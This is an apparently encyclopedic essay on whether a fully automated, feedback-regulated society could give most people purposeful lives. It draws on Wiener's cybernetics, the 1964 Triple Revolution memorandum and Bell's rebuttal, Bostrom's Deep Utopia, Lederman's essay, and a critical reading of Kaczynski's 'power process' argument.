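# Whether a stable, cybernetic society could give most people meaningful lives

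## What a stable, cybernetic society would be

A cybernetic society is one whose production and social services run automatically, regulated by feedback, with little human labour, but nobody has built one. The name comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s after the Greek word for "steersman". Engineers and social critics have argued ever since about whether such a society is coming and whether the people in it would have anything to live for. Some expect most of them to live aimlessly, because machines would meet the needs that people now organize their days around. Others point to people today who live on income they don't have to work for and use their freedom well.

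### Feedback and the set point

The usual example is the household thermostat, which Wiener described in *Cybernetics* (1948). Someone chooses a temperature for the room, called the set point. When the house is colder than that, the thermostat opens the damper or increases the flow of fuel oil, and when the house is warmer, it cuts the flow. A thermostat needs a temperature reading, a set point, some way to compare them, and a furnace, but it needs no theory of whether the room cooled because a door was open or the wind changed.

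Feedback means using the measured result of one action to correct the next. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* defines negative feedback as a process in which a mechanism takes in information about the result of its own action, calculates a correction from the difference between that result and a preset goal, and acts to reduce the difference. The mechanism has to measure what happened rather than assume that its action went as planned. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) illustrates this with an elevator. A door that opens because someone has ordered the elevator to that floor is dangerous, since the elevator may have been delayed and a passenger could step into an empty shaft. The door should open only when the elevator is actually there.

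Correction can also make things worse. Wiener's example is a gun that turns slowly because its grease has frozen. A feedback device measures how far the gun lags behind its orders and gives it an extra push. If the push is too hard, the gun swings past its target and has to come back, and the swings may keep growing. Suppose a regulator checks a room's temperature once an hour and corrects it by *k* times its gap from the set point. The gap that remains is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, a gap of 4 degrees shrinks to 2 and then to 1. With *k* = 1.5, the gap goes from 4 to −2 to 1, so the room overshoots and then settles. With *k* = 2.5, it goes from 4 to −6 to 9, and every correction makes the next error bigger. The temperature settles only if *k* is between 0 and 2, and above 2 the regulator does worse than no correction at all.

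Wiener thought the same analysis applied to "the organic responses of society itself". If a government guarantees that no household's income will fall below 2,000 a month, the set point is 2,000, the tax records supply the reading, and the correction is a payment. Either a person or a machine may make the correction. In one of Wiener's examples, a railway signalman pulls a lever, checks a telltale in the signal tower to see whether the signal moved, and decides what to do next. He is a human link in the loop, which a thermostat doesn't have. Societies today use both arrangements. A central bank's committee looks at inflation and votes on an interest rate, while unemployment insurance pays out more in a slump without anyone voting on it. In a cybernetic society, most loops would run like the insurance, with software in place of the clerks. The drawback, which Wiener pointed out in *Some Moral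 and Technical Consequences of Automation*, is that machines may finish a task long before anyone understands how they are doing it, so human criticism can come too late to matter.

A regulator corrects only what it measures. Income is easier to measure than loneliness, so a system could keep every household at its guaranteed income for fifty years without addressing whether anyone had a reason to get up. Someone also has to choose the regulator's target, as someone sets a thermostat. Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He described a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and within a week or two was clearly fascinated by the mechanism but uninterested in the music. A society could similarly regulate itself very well without deciding what purposes the regulation should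 serve.

### Automation, correction and stability come apart

The phrase "stable, cybernetic society" combines three features that people who argue about it tend to conflate. Production without labour means machines make the goods and run the services. Automatic correction means the system recovers from disruptions such as droughts and epidemics without waiting for someone to notice and organise a response. Long-run stability means the arrangement lasts for generations.

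Each of these can exist alone. An economy could automate its factories and leave the displaced workers with nothing, because automation doesn't by itself provide them with an income. Modern welfare states make many corrections automatically, yet most of their working-age adults still work. Farming villages have kept the same fields and customs for centuries through hard labour, with little protection against a bad harvest. Good regulation also doesn't guarantee that a system will last. A thermostat, for example, can hold a house at 20 degrees only until the heating oil runs out.

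Production without labour, automatic correction and stability are worth separating because people fear different things about each. The worry about idleness concerns production without labour. The worry that nothing a person does makes any difference concerns automatic correction, because a system that makes up every shortfall will also make up the one a volunteer would have filled. A town could hand its farms over to machines but keep its flood watch in human hands, and its people would then have leisure and still be needed when a flood threatened. The complaint that nothing new would ever happen usually confuses stability with a lack of any change, but steady food supplies don't determine what people paint or believe, or whom they marry.

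### From Wiener to the Triple Revolution

During the Second World War Wiener worked on the mathematics of prediction for anti-aircraft fire, and the automatic factory he later described resembles a gun that aims itself. A central computing machine takes readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and controls motors and clutches. He expected the machine to replace clerks as readily as assembly-line workers, and in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* he guessed that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to come into full use.

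Wiener hoped that the end of repetitive factory work might be "the source of leisure necessary for man's full cultural development", but he allowed that it might equally produce results as trivial as most of what radio and the movies had produced so far. He was gloomier about the transition. He argued that an automatic machine is the exact economic equivalent of slave labour, and that whoever competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". Two meetings with business managers had made him somewhat more hopeful by 1954, but a decade later, in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc*, he treated unemployment from automation as more than a conjecture.

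Wiener also worried about how machines might be used politically. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in 1948 and imagined a governing machine that would collect information on production, markets and opinion and work out the state's best move. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take power by itself, and that the danger was some group of people using it "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". He didn't have much faith in society's existing regulators either. In the last chapter of *Cybernetics*, quoted in the web essay *Norbert Wiener*, he accused some optimists of an "overvaluation" of the homeostatic, or self-steadying, elements in society.

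Michael (1962) later coined the word "cybernation" in a footnote in *Cybernation*, to avoid repeating "automation" and "computers". It soon came to mean the two working together as a self-regulating system. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) used it in that sense in a memorandum sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964, which described three upheavals, in production, weapons and human rights. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker.

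The Committee wrote that cybernation had created "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. It argued that because Americans got their right to consume through their jobs, people displaced by machines fell back on minimal welfare payments and could no longer buy much. Firms then made fewer goods, which cost other workers their jobs too. Poverty could therefore persist next to factories capable of ending it, with nothing to correct the problem. The Committee counted 38 million poor Americans, almost a fifth of the nation, and estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official figure.

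The Committee proposed cutting the link between jobs and income by giving every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right". It also wanted planning agencies, under democratic control, to gather people's stated needs from every level of society into a national inventory. This would have been a feedback loop, with elected representatives debating the set points. The Committee argued that society could now "set the citizen free to make his own choice of occupation", and the signers expected teaching, learning and other creative activities to absorb many of the people whom production no longer needed. They admitted that they could not predict what people would do in the long run. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald dissented from the short-term plans for public works and new jobs, which they thought better suited to an economy of scarcity. A White House aide replied in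 April and promised "thoughtful consideration".

### Why the forecast failed, and why it is back

The best-known rebuttal was "The Bogey of Automation", an essay by the sociologist Daniel Bell published in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. By then Bell was a member of the commission on automation that Congress had set up a year earlier, according to the same magazine's review of the commission's report. He read the Committee as making three claims and rejected all of them.

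Bell replied that it was speculation to call cybernation a radical break. Ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process. The Department of Labor had studied 36 large industries and thought that computers might control production in only 14 of them, 8 of which were already highly mechanised. He also said that nobody could properly measure whether technological change was accelerating, and that the nearest available measure, output per man-hour, gave little evidence that it was. Output per man-hour had risen by about 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and 3 per cent since the war. But much of that gain came from farming, as surplus workers left the land. In manufacturing the post-war figure was 2.5 per cent.

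Bell considered unemployment serious, but "not because of automation". If 70 million workers each become 3 per cent more productive every year, the economy must add about two million jobs a year to keep unemployment from rising, and the baby boom was about to add another million and a half people to the workforce annually. But growth had slowed from 3.8 per cent a year in 1947–57 to 3.1 per cent in 1957–62. Computers did little harm to workers where the employer was growing. A survey of 1,325,000 federal employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, and nearly all of those had stayed in government work. Bell added that the country was short of hospitals, schools and transport, and would need everyone's labour to build them.

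A correspondent objected in The New York Review of Books that Bell had given productivity figures too much weight, given how widely the rival measures disagreed. That is a fair criticism of his second point, but it doesn't help the Committee, which had based its own case for acceleration on three years of the same statistic.

Later employment figures supported Bell. The Committee had expected private industry to create no significant number of new jobs. Veal (2009), in *The Elusive Leisure Society*, a history of such forecasts, reports that the American labour force grew by 68 million between 1968 and 2007, and that public and private services accounted for all of the growth. Machines took over much of manufacturing, and people found other work providing services to one another. By 1973 Bell was calling all such forecasts "technological euphoria". Veal quotes his answer to whether the economic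 problem had been solved as "no, or not for a long time".

This settled the economics of the 1960s, but not how people would live if the forecast ever came true, which was already in dispute. Michael Harrington, who had signed the memorandum, feared in *Statues of Daedalus* (Harrington, 1965) that living with freedom might take more ingenuity than subsisting under necessity had. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, dismissed such fears in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, mocking the "criers of alarm" who pictured people droning through their days in unwanted leisure.

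Advances in AI have reopened the question. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews what is known about the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses to judge how people might fare if paid work became less necessary or less available. *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (Collier, 2026) starts from the question of what people will do all day if AI surpasses them at all economically necessary labour. *The Cybernation Revolution*, from Free Systems, a newsletter on the politics of AI, describes the experts of 1964 as badly wrong but suggests that this time could be different.

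### Four ways a life can go well or badly

Whether people would be all right in such a society depends on what "all right" means. Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant a person's day-to-day feelings are. Psychologists measure it by asking people how they feel at random moments, or how they felt yesterday. Life satisfaction is how a person rates their life as a whole, for example 7 out of 10. Researchers call the two together subjective wellbeing.

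Felt purpose is the sense of having lasting aims that direct what one does. Surveys try to measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements about having a direction in life. A life has objective meaning if it is worthwhile regardless of what the person living it thinks. Questionnaires can't measure that, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of and whether it exists. "Meaning in life" can refer to either felt purpose or objective meaning, which causes a lot of confusion. "Flourishing" is broader and also includes health and relationships.

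An invented example shows how widely a person's mood, rating of her life, sense of purpose and effect on the world can differ. Ines has spent twenty years recording lichens on churchyard walls, because lichens die back in dirty air and she wants her town to know what it is breathing. She is cold for most of her hours outdoors and her knees hurt, so anyone who sampled her mood on a weekday would find it poor. Yet she rates her life 8 out of 10 and has as much purpose as anyone in the town. But the town installed air sensors nineteen years ago, the traffic system responds to them automatically, and nobody has ever opened her notebooks. If a life gets its meaning from the difference it makes, her life has less meaning than she believes.

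Then she finds out about the sensors. She stops going out, and her mornings become warm, idle and rather pleasant. Her rating of her life drops to 5, and she has no aims beyond the end of the week. In the afternoons she sits with a neighbour who is losing his memory, mostly because he lives next door, and it doesn't occur to her that this matters. On many accounts of objective meaning, though, it is the most worthwhile thing she has done in years.

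After the discovery, Ines is aimless, in that she lacks goals that she cares about and that organise her time. A survey of her mood wouldn't detect this. So evidence that people without work feel fine from hour to hour doesn't show that they aren't aimless, though it is evidence against the prediction that they would be miserable. Ines's lack of purpose also doesn't mean that her life has become worthless.

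### What the two sides disagree about

It can be true both that a stable, cybernetic society would leave people aimless and that some people already use such systems to pursue what they want, because the first claim is a generalisation about most people and the second needs only a few examples. Both would fit a town of a thousand on a guaranteed income where 200 people compose music, breed sheep or raise children with great conviction, 600 drift, and the rest are somewhere in between.

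The examples rule out the extreme view that security destroys purpose in everyone who has it. Concluding that most people could have both security and purpose requires a further premise, either that the people in the examples are much like everyone else or that everyone else could acquire whatever helps them. Most of the real disagreement is about that premise.

The question is ambiguous in two ways. First, it can be about what would happen or what could happen. Someone can believe that most people would drift if machines took over and nothing else changed, and also that most could live with purpose if education and custom changed too. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution expected "physical and psychological misery" if the country left the change to the market, which is why it asked for new schools and planning bodies as well as a guaranteed income. Second, the question doesn't specify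 a standard of comparison, and many people with jobs are already aimless. A cybernetic society in which 40 per cent of people lacked purpose would be much worse than the present if the current figure were 10 per cent, but an improvement if it were 50.

A retired teacher who lives on a pension and restores old clocks still relies on the work of nurses, lorry drivers and power-station engineers. If she wanted to be needed again, a school would probably take her back two mornings a week. Her life is good evidence about freedom from work, but much weaker evidence about a world in which nobody's work is needed, which no one has yet experienced.

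## Whether one person's effort still matters when the system corrects everything

One of the main arguments for expecting aimlessness in a cybernetic society starts from the possibility that the retired teacher might find no school that needed her. A goal is worth pursuing partly because the effort changes how things turn out. A good regulator cancels changes in whatever it regulates, and a cybernetic society would have regulators on most of the things that people now work for, such as food, health and safety. Whatever anyone did about those things, the result would be roughly the same, so working at them would lose its point.

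The claim about goals has some support among philosophers. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) describes Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life as requiring a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Metz's condition concerns objective meaning, but felt purpose seems to depend on something similar, since few people would keep carrying water to a tank they knew refilled itself.

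### How much a regulator cancels

Engineers can calculate how much of a contribution survives. Suppose that automatic kitchens feed a district, with a target of 1,000 meals a day. They compare the number of meals people receive with the target and cook *L* times the gap. Engineers call *L* the loop gain, and it measures how strong the correction is. If volunteers cook another *d* meals, the total *y* is

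*y* = *L*(1,000 − *y*) + *d*

and solving for *y* gives

*y* = 1,000*L*/(1 + *L*) + *d*/(1 + *L*).

Suppose a district's kitchens aim for 1,000 meals a day and cook *L* meals for every meal the total falls short of that target. If volunteers cook *d* meals, the total rises by only *d*/(1 + *L*). *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the same factor, 1/(1 + *L*), for any disturbance added to the output of a simple feedback loop. With *L* = 99, the district gets 990 meals a day without volunteers. If volunteers cook 100 meals, it gets 991, because the kitchens cut their own output from 990 to 891. A thief who stole 100 meals a day would lower the total by only one, because the kitchens would cook 99 more.

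Many regulators go further and keep increasing the correction for as long as any gap remains. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, show that a stable loop of this kind can settle only where the gap is zero. The district would then get exactly 1,000 meals with or without the volunteers. The volunteers could not escape the correction by working quietly, because the kitchens need only count the meals. Lehigh University's *ME 343* slides (2009) point out that feedback reduces a disturbance without measuring it.

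The volunteers did cook 100 meals that people ate, though. They also left the kitchens with 99 fewer meals to cook, which is worth something if food or energy is scarce, but very little if machines can make almost anything for almost nothing. So it matters whether purpose requires someone to produce something good or to leave the world better than it would otherwise have been. A woman who makes dinner for her friends has produced a dinner, even if a machine would otherwise have made one. The argument from regulation works only if producing the dinner isn't enough to give her purpose.

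The figure of 1 meal in 100 is an illustration, and its assumptions would often fail in real societies. It assumes that the kitchens have spare capacity. If a flood had cut them to 800 meals a day, all 100 of the volunteers' meals would count. It also assumes that the kitchens have time to adjust. A correction as strong as *L* = 99, applied all at once, would make the total swing wildly, as the room did when its regulator overcorrected, so the correction has to build up gradually. The Lehigh slides warn that high gain is dangerous for this sort of reason. Dahleh and colleagues advise designers to use a high gain for slow changes and a low one for fast changes, partly because fast changes in a reading tend to be measurement noise. So a health system that cancelled out the effect of a year of volunteering might not reduce the effect of a passer-by stopping someone's bleeding before the ambulance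 comes.

A regulator can even magnify a contribution that comes at certain intervals. Suppose the volunteers cook 100 meals a day every other week, and the kitchens correct each week for the whole of the previous week's error. The kitchens will then cook 1,000 meals a day in the weeks when the volunteers come and 900 in the weeks when they don't. The district's supply alternates between 1,100 and 900 meals a day, which is twice the swing the volunteers would have caused on their own. They do make a difference, but hardly the one they hoped for. Dahleh and colleagues describe a general limit called the "waterbed effect", in which reducing a feedback loop's response to disturbances at some frequencies increases its response at others.

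Changing the target works much better than adding meals. In the same equation, raising the target from 1,000 to 1,100 raises the total from 990 to 1,089, which is 99 per cent of the intended increase. Someone who wants the district to eat better can therefore do more at the meeting that sets the target than in the kitchen. Taking part in that meeting could be satisfying in a district of 200 people, but in a country of 50 million each person would have only a very small share in the decision.

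### Floors, and what nobody regulates

The kitchens cut back when volunteers add meals, but many safety nets correct only shortfalls, as the income guarantee of 2,000 a month does. A household whose earnings rise from 2,400 to 2,700 keeps the full 300. If its earnings rise from 1,500 to 1,800, it gains nothing, because the guarantee brings its income to 2,000 in both cases. If they rise from 1,900 to 2,200, it gains 200. An income floor therefore cancels the efforts of people well below it but not of those already above it, and if machines did most of the paid work, most households might be below it. Paying everyone a flat 2,000 on top of their earnings would avoid this problem, because every extra 300 earned would add 300 to their income.

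A regulator also controls only some variables and leaves the rest alone. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, based his account of regulation on what he called essential variables. Di Paolo (2006) defines these as physiological quantities strongly linked to survival, such as body temperature and oxygen intake, which an organism must keep within viable limits. In a passage of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), reprinted in the blog post *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 8* (2019), Ashby argues that a good regulator stops disturbances from reaching the essential variables. For example, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot can't tell whether it is gusty outside, and someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like. A skilled provider can bring a family through hard times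 without them noticing anything unusual.

The provider in that last example has a purposeful year, while the family feels nothing. In a cybernetic society, machines would be the provider and people would be the family, kept safe without seeing how and with few clues about where their help might be useful.

Still, a person whose body holds its temperature near 37 degrees can go out in the snow, and a society could likewise keep food, shelter and medical care within safe limits and let everything else vary. If ten people started a choir, no mechanism would close another to compensate. Founding a choir would be as futile as cooking for the automatic kitchens if a council set a target of one per thousand residents and subsidised or disbanded choirs to meet it, but a society can use feedback without setting such a target. The argument therefore applies less to a society that regulates fewer things.

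Even a society that regulated only the essentials would regulate problems such as hunger and disease, which are the focus of the most serious work today. People would still be free to make a difference, but only in areas that matter less.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Effort could also become redundant because machines do things better. A regulator would not cancel out a choir's singing, for example, but a machine might sing better. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) is mainly about this kind of redundancy. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines that AI has gone well and brought about a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody's efforts are needed for any practical purpose.

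Hammerton explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do almost all paid work. People no longer have to earn a living, but they still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn Spanish. Bostrom considers this problem "relatively superficial" and thinks a culture that educated people for leisure could deal with it. In deep redundancy, machines would also be better than people at nearly everything people do for themselves and each other.

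Arena Magazine's *a solved world* lists Bostrom's test cases as shopping, exercising, learning and parenting. Someone who spent a happy afternoon shopping for a coat would come home with a worse one than an automated system could have picked to suit her taste. Hammerton cites the example of tiny robots that condition people's bodies while they sleep, which would make exercise unnecessary. People would not need to study if AI could put new knowledge directly into their brains. And if an AI nanny could raise a child better, parents who did it themselves would be giving the child worse care. Arena Magazine reports Bostrom's finding that people do many of the activities they tend to think of as valuable in themselves in large part for their results, and that these activities lose their appeal without those results. A man who says he runs for the love of it may discover that he ran mostly for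 his health once running no longer improves it.

In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities, such as paying rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He wonders what would give a life its shape without those necessities. He is optimistic in the end, and suggests sources of purpose ranging from games to traditions that only people can carry on.

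Deep redundancy would require far more than a cybernetic society. Automatic factories and a guaranteed income would bring shallow redundancy, but people would still have to exercise to build muscle. Bostrom told Johnathan Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that putting a skill directly into a brain would mean reading, interpreting and changing perhaps trillions of synapses without disturbing what was already there. He called this a task for mature superintelligence, and said that until then the best methods are still reading, thinking and talking. A stable cybernetic society might therefore last for generations in which people still had to learn skills such as speaking Spanish through their own effort.

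A person can also refuse a shortcut, but not a regulator. The automatic kitchens adjust to the volunteers whether or not the volunteers want it, while someone who turns down the overnight muscle treatment will be unfit unless she runs. She can no longer think that running is the only way to get fit. People differ in how much that bothers them, and many people bake bread even though they could walk to a good bakery.

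### Lederman on the loss of needed work

In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks whether automating all work would destroy something in human life that nothing else could make up for. For two and a half years he had suffered fits of dread at the prospect that everyone might lose their job.

He quotes two optimists who run AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless and that our well-fed society would have no purpose. Sam Altman of OpenAI says that future jobs may look as "fake" to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer, but that the people doing them will find them "incredibly important and satisfying".

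Neither reply is convincing. The people who gave up hunting took up farming, and if they farmed badly they starved. Their example shows that people can exchange one necessary task for another, but it is little evidence of how they would manage with none. Altman's prediction is about how the work will feel, but Ines went on feeling that her lichen records were important for nineteen years after the sensors had made them useless.

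Lederman begins his answer with discovery, which he grew up thinking was one way for a life to go well. Discoveries can run out, because nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen. But he has come to believe that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, not because the discoverer was first. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse, since Fleming was still the one who relieved so much human suffering.

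The example is convincing about priority but less reassuring about automation. Fleming's achievement keeps its value because the alien never sent us any penicillin. If a machine had been due to release the same drug the next morning, Fleming would have saved very few lives, and by Lederman's standard the discovery would have been worth much less.

So the question is mostly about what Lederman calls service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He considers service good in itself and accepts that its disappearance would be a real loss, but he denies that the world would be worse overall. He argues that most work is bad for the people who do it. One of his examples is Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him any time for himself. Luo quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and in 2021 wrote a viral post in praise of "lying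 flat". Lederman also finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of disease and need because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

That is a good reason not to keep disease around for the sake of doctors, but it doesn't settle how much the doctors would lose. Lederman compares their loss to what has happened in a valley in the Italian Alps where his in-laws live. The dialects there have words for every stage of a chestnut's preparation, and every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people no longer speak their local dialect, and they drive up too fast to name the places. The old people grieve over this, but they wouldn't go back fifty years, when meals were less certain. Lederman expects grief over the loss of needed work to be similar, reasonable even though the change is for the better. He told one commenter that many people's hostility to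 the best case is personal grief rather than a well-founded belief that such a world would be worse.

He may be right about people of his own generation and profession, who have built their lives around work. But the young people in the valley who gave up one language still have another, while people who lost the last needed work would have no other needed work to replace it. Lederman thinks that love, art and projects people choose for themselves would more than compensate. He doesn't explain how to weigh those things against being needed, and Hammerton makes much the same complaint about Bostrom.

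### Small effects, and things only one person can give

Most people already have almost no effect on large outcomes. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on Bostrom's book, observes that most of us aren't revolutionising society or pursuing social missions. When a nurse resigns, the hospital hires another, and the country's death rate stays the same. If purpose depended on changing such figures, hardly anyone would have it now.

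A nurse's sense of purpose probably comes from helping particular patients, such as a man who would have gone thirsty tonight if she hadn't come. The labour market would take weeks to replace her, so she matters a good deal in the meantime. In a fully automatic hospital, a machine would reach him within a minute. People have shown that they can live with being replaceable in the long run, but very few have had to live with being replaceable almost immediately.

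Some people also find purpose in belonging to a large effort, however small their share. Lederman describes his research as a little backwater, but he understands enough of others' work to feel part of a common project. He worries less about his contribution shrinking than about machines doing work so far beyond him that he could no longer follow it. If people can still follow the work, this source of purpose might survive a great deal of automation.

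Doing something oneself can also matter apart from the result. *Book Review* notes that people can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and that everyone regards this as cheating. A climber wants to climb the mountain herself, and no machine can do that for her. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a couple who ask a friend to give a wedding speech. They might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written all of it, even if it was very good. Bostrom's point about hidden instrumental value limits this argument, which applies only to the part of an activity that people would still want if it were no longer useful.

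People also have a more practical reason to keep doing things that machines do better. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that even when AI can supply most of the products of learning, people need to be able to challenge its output, refuse it, and rebuild a practice without it. A district in which no one had cooked for thirty years couldn't give up its automatic kitchens, even if people disliked the food, because no one would know how to cook without them. On this view, the volunteers have a reason to keep cooking even though their work barely changes the daily total.

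Finally, some results can't come from a substitute. A regulator can make sure that everyone has company, but if a woman wants her brother to come to her recital, a more attentive stranger in his seat doesn't help. Similarly, Bostrom told Bi that a robot that replaced a parent might do the job better, but the child would lose the continuation of a particular relationship. He thinks this could be a loss even if the robot were so good a copy that nobody noticed.

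People might stop wanting the brother. Greenberg has a friend who still prefers to talk over her problems with him rather than with an AI, but some of her other friends now prefer the AI. Bostrom suspects that insisting on real people may be a generational habit. If so, the brother would have less to do, even though an AI still wouldn't be anybody's brother.

Parenting is the hardest case, because a child needs both a particular person's love and competent care. Lederman reports Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might give up child-rearing, since a robot would never snap at the child and it would be selfish to get in its way. Lederman replies that at least some care meets only small needs, so the value of helping one another could outweigh the harm of doing it less well. That seems right for making porridge and reading bedtime stories, but wrong for spotting meningitis, where most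 parents would want the machine to take over at once.

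## The argument that secure lives lack effort and end in boredom

A person whose help still made a difference might have very little she needed to do. Even if the automatic kitchens never cut back when volunteers cooked, most people in the district would still have their food, rent and medicine taken care of. Some critics of secure societies think this alone would make people miserable, or at least aimless.

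People who argue that secure lives end in boredom give two explanations, which are easily confused. Some say that people need effort, so a life that requires none goes wrong. Others say that pleasure comes from satisfying desires, so people who already have everything they want have no pleasures left. An astronomer waiting ten years for a comet has an unsatisfied desire, but nothing she does will bring the comet sooner. She is at risk of boredom if it comes from a lack of effort, but not if it comes from a lack of desire. To remedy a lack of effort, a society would need to give people harder things to do. To remedy a lack of desire, it would need to give them new things to want, or pleasures that don't depend on wanting anything.

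### The power process

*Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kaczynski, 1995) gives the most detailed version of the argument from effort. Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician, gave up a post at Berkeley to live alone in a cabin in Montana. He murdered three people and died in a federal prison, as Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) recounts. We can't infer from the murders whether he was right about boredom, and people who hurt nobody have held similar views. Mosaic quotes the judgement that his ideas about technology were "neither original nor wholly ill-founded" and owed much to Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology who never became a radical opponent of it.

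Kaczynski argues that people have a need, probably biological, for what he calls the power process. Its four elements are having a goal, making an effort, attaining the goal, and having some autonomy throughout. A woman who mends her own roof before winter has all four. If a machine mends it, she has a dry house but has made no effort. If she works under a foreman who tells her where to put each nail, she has no autonomy. If the rain comes through every year whatever she does, she never attains her goal. Kaczynski thinks that some people need little autonomy, and that half a dozen people who plan and carry out a job together usually have enough.

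To show that power without effort isn't enough, Kaczynski imagines a man who can have anything just by wishing for it. The man enjoys himself at first, then becomes bored and demoralised, and may end up clinically depressed. As historical evidence, Kaczynski says that leisured aristocracies usually became bored and decadent, while those that had to fight to keep their power did not. But he names no aristocrat who declined in this way, and the ones he does describe kept busy by writing, hunting or studying animals.

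Kaczynski divides human drives into those that people can satisfy with minimal effort, those that take serious effort, and those that no amount of effort will satisfy. The power process consists of satisfying the second group, such as a hunter-gatherer's need for food. In modern society, Kaczynski says, people get food and shelter in exchange for turning up to work and obeying, which takes hardly any effort. Some kinds of security now belong to the third group, since nobody can personally make sure that a nuclear power station is safe or that food is free of pesticides. Love and status often still take effort, but he thinks they don't take enough to satisfy most people. He argues that because so few drives remain in the second group, people pursue wants that advertisers have created and goals that they have set for themselves.

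A cybernetic society would widen the gap, because people would no longer even have to go to work. Good regulation would also protect them from epidemics, economic slumps and failed harvests, which individuals can't prevent. Kaczynski ought to welcome this, since on his account fewer hopeless struggles should mean less anger and defeat. But the society would also create some hopeless struggles of its own, such as the volunteers' attempt to add to what the automatic kitchens provide.

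### Surrogate activities

Kaczynski admits that not every leisured aristocrat is bored. Emperor Hirohito of Japan, who never had to work for a living, became a distinguished marine biologist. Kaczynski calls this a surrogate activity, meaning the pursuit of a goal that someone adopts merely to have something to work towards.

To identify surrogate activities, Kaczynski imagines that a person had to spend most of his time and energy meeting his biological needs, and that this exercised his mind and body in varied and interesting ways. If the person wouldn't then feel seriously deprived by not reaching the goal he pursues now, his pursuit of it is a surrogate activity. Kaczynski is fairly sure that Hirohito wouldn't have missed studying the anatomy of sea creatures if he had needed to hunt for food. He thinks that much science, sport, art and charitable work is also surrogate activity, as is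 making money beyond the point of comfort. He excludes love because most people would feel deprived if they never had a relationship, however interesting the rest of their lives.

He argues that people need goals that take serious effort, and that they need to reach some of them, largely under their own direction. A secure society, he says, supplies the necessities of life for almost no effort, and the goals people adopt instead satisfy most of them less than goals they would have wanted anyway. He concludes that most people in a secure society will be unsatisfied, however busy they keep themselves.

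The claim that necessities take almost no effort is economic, and would be true by definition in a cybernetic society. The claims about needing effort and about substitute goals are psychological, so evidence could settle them. Experiments on idleness bear on the need for effort. But even if that need is as strong as Kaczynski believed, the argument fails if substitute goals can satisfy it, because many people in a secure society could then live as Hirohito did.

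### Adjusting people to the system

If the industrial system survived, Kaczynski expected it to stop adapting to people's needs and start adapting people to its own. He thought its survival would probably be decided within 40 to 100 years, between 2035 and 2095. In one of his scenarios, machines do all the work and a small, soft-hearted elite controls them. The elite makes sure everyone has enough to eat, a healthy upbringing and "a wholesome hobby", and arranges treatment for anyone who is still dissatisfied. It also has to alter people, biologically or psychologically, until they either lose their need for the power process or can satisfy it with something harmless. He allowed that such people might be happy, but compared them to domestic animals.

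This could happen in a system that works by feedback. If people complain that a room is cold, a regulator can turn up the heating, but it could also reduce the complaints by giving people a drug that stops them from feeling the cold. A system that aimed at a certain level of reported satisfaction could use either method, and the drug might well be cheaper.

The prediction also makes the theory hard to refute. If people in a cybernetic society were restless and depressed, Kaczynski would have been right, and if they were content, his followers could say that someone had adjusted them. A fair test would require defining beforehand what counts as adjustment, such as mass medication or treatment that people can't refuse, and then checking whether people are content without it.

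Kaczynski also wrote that he would oppose industrial society even if most people were satisfied, partly because he considered it demeaning to meet one's need for the power process through surrogate activities. Evidence that people are content could not refute this objection, because it is a judgement about what makes a life worthwhile. He gives no reason for it that would persuade someone who admires Hirohito's marine biology.

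Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, argues that Kaczynski's case against technology rests mainly on judgements of this kind. Kaczynski counts technology's harms and leaves out its benefits, although average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He also excuses natural harms, saying that hunter-gatherers could accept disease stoically. Moen asks why people today couldn't be equally stoical about the problems technology causes. Kaczynski answers that nobody is to blame for a disease, whereas other people impose pollution on us. Moen replies that this difference matters for assigning blame but not for comparing how good two lives are.

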